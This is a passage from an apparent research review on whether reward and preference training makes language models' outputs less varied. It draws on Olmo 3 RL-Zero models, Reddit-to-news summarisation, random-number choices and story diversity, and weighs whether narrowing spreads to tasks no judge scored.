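| Pass@32 | 16% | 23% | 29% | 36% |

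Ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles cut hypothesising in mathematics by 71% and backtracking by 80%, although neither puzzle stage had scored a mathematics answer. On two easier mathematics sets, the falls were 74% to 83%. On the puzzles, both behaviours fell by 95% to 98% over 20 training steps. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model could usually find the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives rarely improved the result, so training made it rarer. The model then kept this habit in mathematics, where the first approach is more often wrong.

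This is good evidence that a way of reasoning learned under a judge can spread to problems the judge never scored. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because the classifier counts steps within an answer, not how much several answers to one problem differ. A model could give 32 answers that never backtrack and still try 32 different approaches. The loss is also measured from the puzzle SFT stage just before, which had introduced nearly all of the exploratory steps. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still hypothesised far more often than before any puzzle training.

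Pass@32 rose even though the exploratory steps fell. Before reinforcement learning, 86 of the model's 3,200 answers were correct, and they covered 23 problems. Afterwards, 91 were correct, and they covered 29. Pass@1 hardly changed, so the correct answers had spread across more problems, whereas in Song and colleagues' Qwen runs they had become concentrated on fewer. The amount of training may explain some of this difference. Maniparambil and colleagues went through their puzzles once, in at most 70 steps, while Song and colleagues trained for up to 700 steps and repeated their questions many times.

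### What the novelty bonus recovered

The researchers also trained a version of the model with a novelty bonus, which gave correct puzzle solutions extra reward for unusual reasoning. For each solution, they took the 100 tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability before reinforcement learning, averaged how surprising those tokens were, and compared the result with the averages for other correct solutions to the same puzzle. The bonus could add or subtract at most 0.2, compared with a reward of about 1 for a fully solved board, and wrong solutions received no bonus.

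On OlymMATH-Hard, this version backtracked as often as the model had after SFT and recovered about 60% of the hypothesising. Its pass@32 was 36%, compared with 29% for ordinary reinforcement learning. One geometry problem, which asks for the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron, shows how trying alternatives can help. By convention, the answer is the smaller of the two angles the lines make. The model from the ordinary run failed all 32 attempts, giving the larger angle in 14 of them. In one successful attempt, the model with the bonus also calculated the larger angle at first, then rechecked it in other coordinate systems and switched to the smaller one.

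The seven-point gain is uncertain. Of the 100 problems, both versions solved 20, only the bonus version solved another 16, and only the ordinary version solved another 9. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. For each run, the researchers also reported the checkpoint that scored highest on this same test. On the easier OlymMATH set, the bonus version scored two points lower at pass@32, and on the AIME 2025 competition it scored about one point higher.

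The gain is also only loosely linked to the recovered steps. Maniparambil and colleagues looked at the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, searching for hypothesising and backtracking close together in the same answer. They found this in 3 of the 24 correct answers and 8 of the 488 wrong ones. The pattern was about eight times as common among the correct answers, but 21 of the 24 lacked it. They describe the analysis as diagnostic and do not claim that it proves a cause. They also point out that they tested one model and one family of training algorithms, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other models or algorithms.

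### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk and colleagues ran an older test of a change of subject, in which models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles. They compared the SFT model, the model after reinforcement learning, and best-of-16 selection from the SFT model's summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit and news, followed by reinforcement learning and then SFT.

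The judge's standard also applied to the new subject. The reward model agreed with people's choices between two summaries 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. People also agreed with one another less often about news, so the lower figure may not reflect a loss of accuracy. This supports treating news summarization as the same task the judge scored, with new material.

Reinforcement learning made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT did, while their NLI diversity hardly changed. The main results give these diversity scores for prompts from the test set, without a separate figure for news, so they show that quality carried over to news articles but not whether narrowing did. In early experiments on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected this was because their measures suit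 short outputs better than long ones.

In the same study's comparison across prompts, summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after reinforcement learning, a further hint that narrowing can be general. Best-of-16 used the same reward model without changing the weights, and it kept variety across posts at least as high as SFT did on measures of wording and meaning. The reward model's choices alone therefore do not explain the effect, which probably depends on how training changed the model.

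In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the same change of subject again, with newer models and more training methods. They also tested moves from engineering questions to cooking questions and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. They measured diversity only for summarisation, and only with Llama-3.1-8B.

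Preference training on Reddit affected the news summaries. After SFT on Reddit summaries, a judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to the human ones 59.6% of the time on Reddit and 36.1% of the time on news. DPO on Reddit preferences raised these figures to 89.9% and 58.1%, gains of about 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. Since training changed quality on news this much, it could also have changed diversity there.

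The diversity scores come from 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. ORPO, in the table below, combines imitation and preference training in one stage, and PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Training | Semantic diversity (SBERT) |
|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 0.46 |
| SFT on Reddit and news summaries | 0.31 |
| ORPO on Reddit preferences | 0.32 |
| DPO on Reddit preferences | 0.24 |
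| PPO with teacher-made news data | 0.22 |
| GRPO with teacher-made news data | 0.25 |
| DPO and similar methods with teacher-made news data | 0.07 to 0.08 |

DPO's score is 48% below that of SFT on Reddit, and ORPO's is 30% below. These figures show carry-over to a new subject only if the 500 prompts were news articles. If they were Reddit posts, the models narrowed on the scored task. Karouzos and colleagues do not say which they used when they describe the measurement, so we cannot calculate a carry-over ratio from these scores. The judge may also not be the cause of the narrowing. In the same table, adding news summaries to the SFT data lowered diversity to 0.31, about the same as ORPO, without any preference training.

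The models with the lowest scores learned from teacher-made data. A larger model summarised each news article, and the researchers automatically labelled its summary as better than the original human one, without a judge comparing the two. The labels also came from the news domain, so the models narrowed on material they had trained on, which is not carry-over. The result does show how strongly a single teacher can narrow a model, as the uniform teachers did for Olmo 3.

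The same study includes more direct evidence from news summaries by a model that had learned its preferences on Reddit. Models trained on the teacher's news summaries often fell into a fixed pattern, opening with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues or recommends. The full pattern appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the teacher's own rate of 10.5%. It appeared in about 0.2% of summaries from models trained on Reddit, and in about the same share of human-written summaries. In the three examples shown, the Reddit-trained DPO model also kept a different tone for each article, on food fads, a Greek island and football. That counts against a single learned template spreading to news. However, the search covered only the teacher's pattern and compared summaries of different articles, so 16 summaries of one article could still have become more alike.

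The cooking questions suggest that style can spread even where nobody measured diversity. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers wrote mainly about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. When the researchers told the judge model to penalise answers in the wrong field's style, the DPO model's score on cooking questions fell by 3.8 points. But a model trained to imitate cooking answers lost 3.5 points under the same judge, so most of that drop probably has little to do with engineering style.

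## Does rewarding only mathematics or code narrow stories and chat?

Rewarding one kind of task, such as mathematics, and measuring variety in another, such as stories, is a stricter test than moving from Reddit posts to news articles. The RL-Zero models in the Olmo 3 family come close to providing this test because they skipped SFT and DPO, and most were trained with rewards for a single subject.

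### Thirteen models and fifteen tasks

In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues tested a base model with 7 billion parameters and 12 models trained from it. Three came from the Think line and three from the Instruct line, with one from each line after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six were RL-Zero models. Four were trained with rewards for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix of tasks, respectively. The last two, from the later Olmo 3.1 release, were trained for more steps on mathematics or code.

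*Olmo 3* describes the family's automatic checkers, which compare final mathematical answers with reference answers, run the model's code on test cases, and check whether responses to precise instructions meet every stated constraint. None of them could assess a story. The general mix is harder to classify, because a language model judged general chat in the developers' other reinforcement learning. If one did so here too, chat was a scored task for the model trained on this mix.

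The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories, and requests that touch on people's values. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability. If a model wrote out its reasoning first, they removed it and compared only the final answers.

### Stories stayed as varied as before

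The table gives semantic diversity (SBERT) for four open-ended tasks. Alpaca is a set of general instructions, and PRISM contains questions on which people's values differ.

| Model | WritingPrompts | Alpaca | PRISM | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.319 | 0.408 | 0.335 |
| RL-Zero-Math | 0.543 | 0.309 | 0.393 | 0.313 |
| RL-Zero-Code | 0.533 | 0.178 | 0.367 | 0.262 |
| RL-Zero-IF (instruction following) | 0.546 | 0.176 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
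| RL-Zero-General | 0.523 | 0.155 | 0.372 | 0.279 |
| RL-Zero-Math 3.1 | 0.546 | 0.319 | 0.398 | 0.316 |
| RL-Zero-Code 3.1 | 0.539 | 0.314 | 0.394 | 0.315 |

Rewarding mathematics did not make stories more alike. Their diversity was 0.543, compared with 0.540 for the base model. On GSM8K, the kind of task this model's checker scored, diversity fell 10.5%, from 0.172 to 0.154. The carry-over ratio is therefore about −0.05, which is practically zero.

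This null result is weak evidence because the scored task itself lost so little variety. If the true ratio were 0.3, stories would have fallen only to about 0.523, which is what RL-Zero-General scored. A drop that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between training runs, especially with only one run for most kinds of reward. If the ratio were 1, meaning stories lost as large a share of their variety as mathematics answers did, stories would have fallen to about 0.48, well below the scores of all six models. The result therefore counts against a ratio of 1 but does not rule out a modest effect.

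RL-Zero-Math's small loss of diversity on GSM8K came with a small gain in accuracy. It answered 61% of the problems correctly on a single try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Its accuracy on algebra stayed at about 50%. RL-Zero-Math 3.1 was trained for longer but answered only 55% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and its answers were slightly more varied than the base model's, so there was no loss of diversity to spread to other tasks. The rewards may have changed these models very little. Alternatively, if the test prompts looked unlike the training prompts, they may not have brought out what the models had learned, much as removing a chat template can change a model's behaviour.

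Story quality hardly changed either. When GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's stories with the base model's, RL-Zero-Math won 49.9% of the comparisons, and the other RL-Zero models won between 49% and 55%. The finished Think and Instruct models each won 97%. Rewarding mathematics therefore seems to have changed the model's stories little, although their wording became more varied (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.33). A training method that changed stories more might also narrow them more.

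RL-Zero-Code offers a somewhat better test because it narrowed more on tasks like those it was rewarded for. Its diversity fell by 18% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and by 38% on CRUXEval, which tests predicting a program's output. Its diversity on stories fell by only 1.3%. With MBPP as the scored task, the ratio of story loss to scored-task loss is 0.07. A ratio of 0.3 would have put its story diversity at about 0.51, lower than any of the six models scored.

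On HumanEval, another programming test, however, diversity rose from 0.411 to 0.464. The model solved only 2.7% of those problems on a single try, so nearly all of that diversity was among wrong answers. Averaged over the three code tests, RL-Zero-Code lost about 10% of the base model's diversity, which makes the ratio for stories 0.14.

### The sharp drop on Alpaca

Results differ on chat-like tasks. On Alpaca, SBERT diversity fell by 44% after code rewards, 45% after instruction-following rewards and 51% after the general mix, but only 3% after mathematics rewards. If the 44% drop carried over from code, the loss on Alpaca's general instructions would be more than twice as large, proportionally, as the loss on MBPP's programming problems.

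RL-Zero-Code 3.1 makes that explanation doubtful. It had more training on code, yet its diversity on Alpaca was 0.314, only 1.6% below the base model's. It also solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 2.7% for RL-Zero-Code. If rewarding code narrowed Alpaca answers by itself, further training should have deepened the drop. (The jump on HumanEval may owe more to how the model laid out its code than to better programming, because its score on MBPP was 25.4%, barely above RL-Zero-Code's 24.8%.)

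Karouzos and colleagues give no reason for the drop. They conclude that output length does not explain which models are more diverse, but they support this with average lengths for each task across all 13 models. Those averages cannot show whether RL-Zero-Code's answers to Alpaca became shorter or took on a fixed layout.

Other measures don't show a comparable loss. RL-Zero-Code's Vendi score on Alpaca was 2.1, against 2.2 for the base model. Its NLI diversity rose from 0.68 to 0.97, so its answers implied one another less often.

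The gap between SBERT and Vendi is surprising because both use the same similarities, but a small example can reproduce it. Suppose 13 of 16 answers to a prompt are identical, and the other three are identical to one another but wholly unlike the 13. Of the 120 pairs, 39 combine one answer from each group, so SBERT diversity is 39/120, or 0.325. The Vendi score is 1.6. If instead all 16 answers differ mildly, with a similarity of 0.82 for every pair, SBERT diversity falls to 0.18 but the Vendi score rises to 2.5. A few stray answers can therefore raise SBERT diversity a lot without adding many distinct kinds of answer.

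Something similar may have happened on Alpaca. The base model had similar SBERT diversity on Alpaca and WildBench, but its Vendi score was only 2.2 on Alpaca, compared with 3.5 on WildBench. This could happen if most of its answers to a prompt were alike and a few were very different, perhaps because they were empty or off-topic. Code training could have removed those outliers while making the other answers slightly more varied. The published averages fit this explanation, but confirming it would require reading the answers.

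The same loss of SBERT diversity came with very different changes in quality. GPT-4.1-mini chose the trained model's Alpaca answers over the base model's 55% of the time for RL-Zero-Code, 77% for RL-Zero-General and 33% for RL-Zero-IF. The RL-Zero-IF result resembles what the Olmo 3 developers saw when they rewarded only precise instruction following. As the model got better at meeting constraints, its scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell. A mixture that included chat answers scored by a language model prevented this. Rewarding a single domain can therefore change how a model chats, though the effect on variety is unclear.

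RL-Zero-IF is also a poor example of diversity loss spreading, because its answers became more varied on IFEval, the test closest to its training, where SBERT diversity rose from 0.349 to 0.397. The model may have narrowed on Alpaca, but that narrowing could not have spread from the kind of task that was scored.

### PRISM, WildBench and the type of reward

The evidence that code rewards narrowed chat is more consistent on the other two tasks, where both measures fell. On WildBench, SBERT diversity fell by 22% and the Vendi score fell from 3.5 to 2.9. On PRISM, SBERT diversity fell by 10% and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 4.2. But some WildBench requests may involve programming, which would make them close to the scored task. The losses were again much smaller in RL-Zero-Code 3.1, at 6% on WildBench and 3% on PRISM.

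Code training affected at least one ability outside programming. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed public checkpoints of RL-Zero-Code over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

In this 2026 paper, accuracy on a test of recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% during training. This shows that rewards for code can change behaviour the checker never examined, although the loss was in accuracy rather than variety.

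Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the type of reward predicts how much variety a model keeps. Averaged over the 15 tasks, RL-Zero-IF kept 99% of the base model's SBERT diversity and RL-Zero-Code kept 88%, with RL-Zero-Math in between. They argue that a pass-or-fail test of a program leaves fewer acceptable answers than a rule about format.

RL-Zero-IF ranks first only because its diversity on CRUXEval doubled, from 0.239 to 0.491. Without that task, RL-Zero-IF kept about 93% and RL-Zero-Math about 95%, so their order reverses. RL-Zero-Code is still the least varied of the three, but RL-Zero-Code 3.1 lost much less diversity on chat tasks, which suggests that two runs with the same type of reward can differ as much as runs with different types.

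### News summaries narrowed under every reward

Outside the rewarded subjects, diversity fell most consistently on news summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, all six RL-Zero models lost 25% to 34% of the base model's SBERT diversity, and the Vendi score fell from 3.2 to between 2.3 and 2.4. Losses on the other two sets of summaries were smaller, at 3% to 10% on XSum and 5% to 12% on Reddit posts.

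A mathematics checker never scores summaries, so the 28% loss of diversity in RL-Zero-Math's summaries appears to have spread from its mathematics training. Higher quality doesn't seem to explain the loss, since GPT-4.1-mini chose RL-Zero-Math's summaries over the human-written ones 49% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model's.

But the losses were similar whether the developers had rewarded mathematics, code or instruction following, which suggests a cause that the runs shared. For example, every run may have taught the model to stop when it had finished its answer, whereas the base model sometimes continued into unrelated text. In that case, reinforcement learning could make summaries more alike even if no judge's preference for one kind of solution had spread to them.

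The size of the loss also depends on the sampling settings. CNN/Daily Mail was the only task on which the base model's SBERT diversity was higher under the study's settings (0.279) than under the recommended ones (0.254), so the base model's outputs may have looked unusually varied on this task.

### Where the full pipelines lost their variety

On every task, the Think and Instruct models narrowed far more than any RL-Zero model. The table shows both lines at each of their three stages. Its last column gives the share of the base model's SBERT diversity that remained, averaged over all 15 tasks.

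| Model | WritingPrompts | Alpaca | PRISM | WildBench | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.319 | 0.408 | 0.335 | 100% |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 38% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.154 | 34% |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.146 | 0.091 | 0.173 | 38% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.129 | 62% |
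| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.122 | 39% |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 0.202 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.118 | 34% |

SFT accounts for most of the diversity loss on stories. In the Instruct line, diversity fell by 0.264 between the base model and the end of SFT, by 0.051 at DPO and by 0.023 during reinforcement learning. SFT's share of the total loss is 78% in the Instruct line and 88% in the Think line.

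The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because Instruct SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. The Think data had already cut the diversity of stories by more than half, to 0.240, and the Instruct data raised it slightly, to 0.276. Across the tasks, Instruct SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think SFT had removed.

Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to the wider range of models that wrote the Instruct answers, and they list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. But *Olmo 3* reports that the developers replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so the range may have been narrower than that list implies. Further training on any new data might also have weakened the habits the model had just learned.

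DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity on average in the Instruct line, but 4% in the Think line. The effect on Instruct varied widely by task, with losses of 63% on CRUXEval, 53% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and 9% on stories. On GSM8K, DPO restored diversity equal to 21% of the base model's, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

Reinforcement learning increased diversity in the Think line by an average of 4% of the base level, though not on stories. The researchers suggest that a model with little variety left can recover answers that earlier training suppressed, particularly without a KL penalty. But the Instruct line also had no KL penalty, and its diversity fell by another 5%.

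### Reasoning aloud does not explain the narrow stories

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could itself lead every sample to the same story. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models would answer directly. Without that reasoning, the finished Think model's diversity on stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, recovering only 13% of what it had lost since the base model.

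Skipping the reasoning made summaries much more diverse, although the researchers conclude that it does not restore diversity on any task. On Reddit posts, SBERT diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. Some of this increase may have come from bad summaries, because GPT-4.1-mini rated the Think model's news summaries above the human-written ones 98% of the time with reasoning but only 50% without it.

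### What the judges scored

The full pipelines are a poor test of carry-over to chat because every stage of their training included it.

| Stage | Examples or prompts | Share from chat | How the developers selected or scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 2.27 million | 4% | Checkers filtered some of the code, mathematics and instruction-following answers |
| Think DPO | 200,000 | 21% | The larger model's answer always counted as better |
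| Think reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 20% | Checkers, and a language model for chat |
| Instruct SFT | 2.15 million | 14% | Filtering similar to Think SFT |
| Instruct DPO | 259,922 | 12% | Model size for some pairs, a GPT judge for others |
| Instruct reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 29% | Checkers, and a language model for chat |

The chat shares for SFT and DPO include only prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of chatbot conversations. Other sources also contained general requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

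SFT came before the main judged stages, but judges had already shaped part of its data. About 41% of the Think SFT examples came from sets in which the developers kept only answers that passed a check. For example, they sampled up to 16 solutions per Python problem and removed those that failed test cases written by GPT-4.1. Mathematics and code made up about two thirds of the examples.

The Think model's answers to PRISM questions lost 75% of their SBERT diversity at this stage. The narrowing may have spread from filtered code and mathematics to questions about values. But the stage also included about 90,000 chat examples with answers written by DeepSeek-R1, and the model may have learned a uniform way of answering from those instead.

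Think DPO used preference pairs but no judge in the usual sense. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without comparing the two. Any narrowing at this stage therefore came from learning to favour one model's answers over another's. Instruct DPO combined such pairs with pairs that a GPT model had judged, so its larger losses of diversity cannot be attributed to the judge alone. The judge tended to prefer longer answers, so the developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in chat pairs to 100 tokens.

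In the reinforcement-learning stage, Qwen3 32B scored each chat answer between 0 and 1. It compared some answers with a reference, and scored the quality of answers to open-ended requests without one. The prompts very likely included fiction, because the developers found so much role-play in WildChat that they limited each character to 10 appearances. One character had appeared 1,284 times in an earlier version of the data, which had 57,819 samples.

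Stories therefore cannot count as an unscored task for the finished Think and Instruct models. During the Instruct line's reinforcement learning, SBERT diversity fell by 45% on GSM8K and by 10% on stories. The judge scored other fiction in the same stage and may have narrowed the stories directly, so the ratio of the two drops, 0.23, may not reflect carry-over alone.

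## Do chat-trained models lose variety in tasks that nobody scored?

Stories are a poor test of whether diversity loss in a finished chat model spreads to unscored tasks, because a judge has probably scored some of the model's fiction. Asking for a random number between 0 and 10 is a better test. Preference data consist mostly of comparisons between explanations, advice, summaries and similar text, so judges can rarely have chosen between two random picks, such as 7 and 4. If a chat model still answers 7 nearly every time, direct scoring is probably not the cause.

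Narrowing is also easy to recognise when a model is asked to pick a random number, because every number in the range is an equally good answer and should be equally likely. If the model stops picking 4, it has lost a good answer. Narrowing is harder to judge in story writing, where a model may produce fewer kinds of story only because it has stopped writing bad ones.

The assumption that nobody scored the task could still be wrong. The SFT examples may include requests for random numbers, answered by people or models that pick some numbers more often than others. A judge may also have rewarded a broader behaviour, such as giving a single confident answer whenever a user asks the model to choose between options. Training on mathematics also often rewards specific numbers, though as the results of calculations.

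### Chat models have favourite numbers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four chat models built on it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three come from successive stages of the Tulu 3 training recipe: after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, Meta's own chat version, which was trained with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO.

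The researchers asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to choosing each number equally often. The chat models all favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which measures distance from an equal distribution, was roughly ten or more times as high for the chat models as for the base models. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so chat training may have exaggerated an existing preference.

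If that exaggeration were only a general sharpening of probabilities, a higher sampling temperature should reverse it. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter chat models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The chat models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because the extra randomness went largely into answers outside the permitted range or format. Sharpening is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, which used chat templates for the chat models and plain text for the base model.

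Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every integer in a range directly from the models' next-token probabilities, rather than estimating it by sampling. The main comparison used requests for a number from 1 to 30 and covered 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform than the base model's.

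The table shows five of the pairs, including those with the smallest and largest changes. The effective number here is e raised to the entropy, as in the Vendi score, and would be 30 if every number were equally likely.

| Model | Effective number, base | Effective number, tuned | Most likely number, base | Most likely number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |
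| OLMo-2-7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 4.4 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gives 17 with probability above 0.999. Common sampling settings explain little of the narrowing, because these figures are the models' probabilities before any truncation.

Sharpening would also leave each model's most likely number unchanged, but that number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Some of the tuned models' habits were also new. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the base models gave multiples of 10 about 92% as often as uniform random choice would, while the tuned models almost never gave them. The tuned models seem to have learned what a random number should look like.

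That idea could have come from people. In older surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may contain such human habits, but did not test this. If it does, the models could have learned their favourites from examples, without a judge's preferences spreading from another task.

### The favourite depends on the wording, until SFT

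The base and tuned models in each pair received different prompts, which makes a changed favourite weaker evidence against sharpening. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples to continue, and gave the tuned models a chat request with the start of the answer filled in. Much smaller differences in the prompt can change a base model's favourite.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested this on 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime below 50. They started the model's answer in 100 different ways, from "Final answer:" to "Mission accomplished. Number:", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, the distribution of answers varied greatly with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the distribution was nearly the same whatever the opening, and it closely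 matched one of the 100 that the base model produced.

So an output that seems to have become the most common only after chat training may already have been the base model's most common output under another wording. The researchers picked the closest match from 100 candidates after seeing the result, which makes a good match easier to find. But the match was much closer than the base model's distributions were to one another.

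This loss of sensitivity to wording is different from a loss of per-prompt diversity. A model that gave all 30 numbers equal chances under every wording would be completely insensitive to wording, but its answers to each prompt would be as varied as possible.

Chat models can also still produce the numbers they rarely pick. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one answer, the chat models spread their choices out, usually more evenly than random choices would be. Only about one in 650 truly random lists of ten numbers from 0 to 10 has no repeats, yet a list without repeats was the most common result for every chat model. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did. This is evidence against forgetting as the cause, because the model produces the rarely picked numbers once its earlier choices are in its context.

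### Is SFT responsible, or a judged stage?

Ansari compared only the first and last versions of each model, so the 15 pairs cannot show which stage caused the narrowing. The Tulu models can be used to identify that stage, and West and Potts report the most useful figures, which come from two games that reward unpredictable play.

The first game is rock-paper-scissors, which each model played for 500 games of ten rounds. Its opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In the second game, hide-and-seek, the model chose one of several hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The program can't exploit a player that chooses every option with equal probability. The table shows the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

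| Game and model size | Equal chances | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered the score about twice as much as SFT had. If the rounds were independent, the difference between two models would typically vary by less than two points by chance, so the drops of 9.5 and 12.7 points at DPO are unlikely to be noise. In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered the score slightly more than the later stages combined, but DPO still reduced it by more than 30 points at both model sizes. The final reinforcement-learning stage changed little.

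These results differ from those for Olmo 3's stories, where SFT caused most of the loss. They are good evidence that training on ranked answers can make a model more predictable at a task the ranking rarely covered, since few preference pairs can have been about hiding places. The most plausible objection is that the pairs included many requests to choose or recommend something. If the judge preferred decisive answers to those requests, DPO would have trained a habit similar to the one these games test.

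Besides giving the models fixed favourites, chat training changed how they reacted to earlier rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Every chat model was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

The random-choice tasks suggest a similar division between the stages. In the study by Samanta and colleagues, SFT removed most of the differences between wordings, then DPO and reinforcement learning further concentrated probability on numbers that were already common. After all the stages, the most common numbers in the matching base distribution had 1.43 times their original share of the probability in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. Requests for a number from 1 to 500 were an exception, perhaps because 2,000 answers are too few to measure so many options well.

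### What perplexity adds

In an older study, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used perplexity as a more general measure of confidence. They had four models continue about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic text, then calculated each model's perplexity on its own continuations. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. The PPO and DPO models both started from the SFT model.

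| Model | Base | After SFT | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

For Pythia-1.4B, nearly all of the drop in perplexity came during SFT rather than preference training. Pythia-6.9B shows a similar pattern. But in Pythia-2.8B, both PPO and DPO lowered perplexity by more than SFT had, and in Llama-7B, PPO did. Preference training accounts for 8% to 63% of the total drop, depending on the model and method.

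The SFT data had also been judged. The researchers used about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people had marked the better answer, and trained the models to imitate that answer. Some of the drop in variety at SFT may therefore come from selection, though by human judges. An SFT run on randomly chosen answers from the same pairs would have shown how much.

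Toxic prompts are not clearly an unscored task either. The dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so its pairs include answers to provocative requests. The researchers found that the rejected answers were somewhat more toxic on average than the preferred ones, so preference training rewarded a particular way of handling such material. The perplexity figures therefore show that models became more confident at both steps, but not that the confidence spread from one task to another.

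### Stories after SFT alone

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that stories can become less varied without any preference training. The researchers asked models for a story beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each feature and averaged the results. If every story took place in a forest, the entropy for location would be zero.

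The first comparison covered published base and chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger chat models mostly wrote less varied ones. When a chat model was asked to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one answer, its stories were still less varied than the base model's. With the lists of random numbers, however, seeing earlier choices was enough to spread the later ones out.

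Published chat models have usually been through several stages of training, so this comparison has the same weakness as Ansari's. But the researchers also trained three models from scratch, then gave each one SFT on a Tulu 3 collection of about 939,000 examples, with no DPO or reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Parameters | Entropy, base model | Entropy after SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 17% |
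| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 22% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 20% |

SFT alone removed about a fifth of the entropy. Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with model size. That conclusion depends mainly on the published models, because the loss didn't increase steadily across their three models and was largest at 1 billion parameters.

A further experiment suggests that ordinary SFT has this effect because it teaches a model which subjects to write about as well as how to write. The researchers trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The fewer topics the training stories covered, the less varied the model's own stories were.

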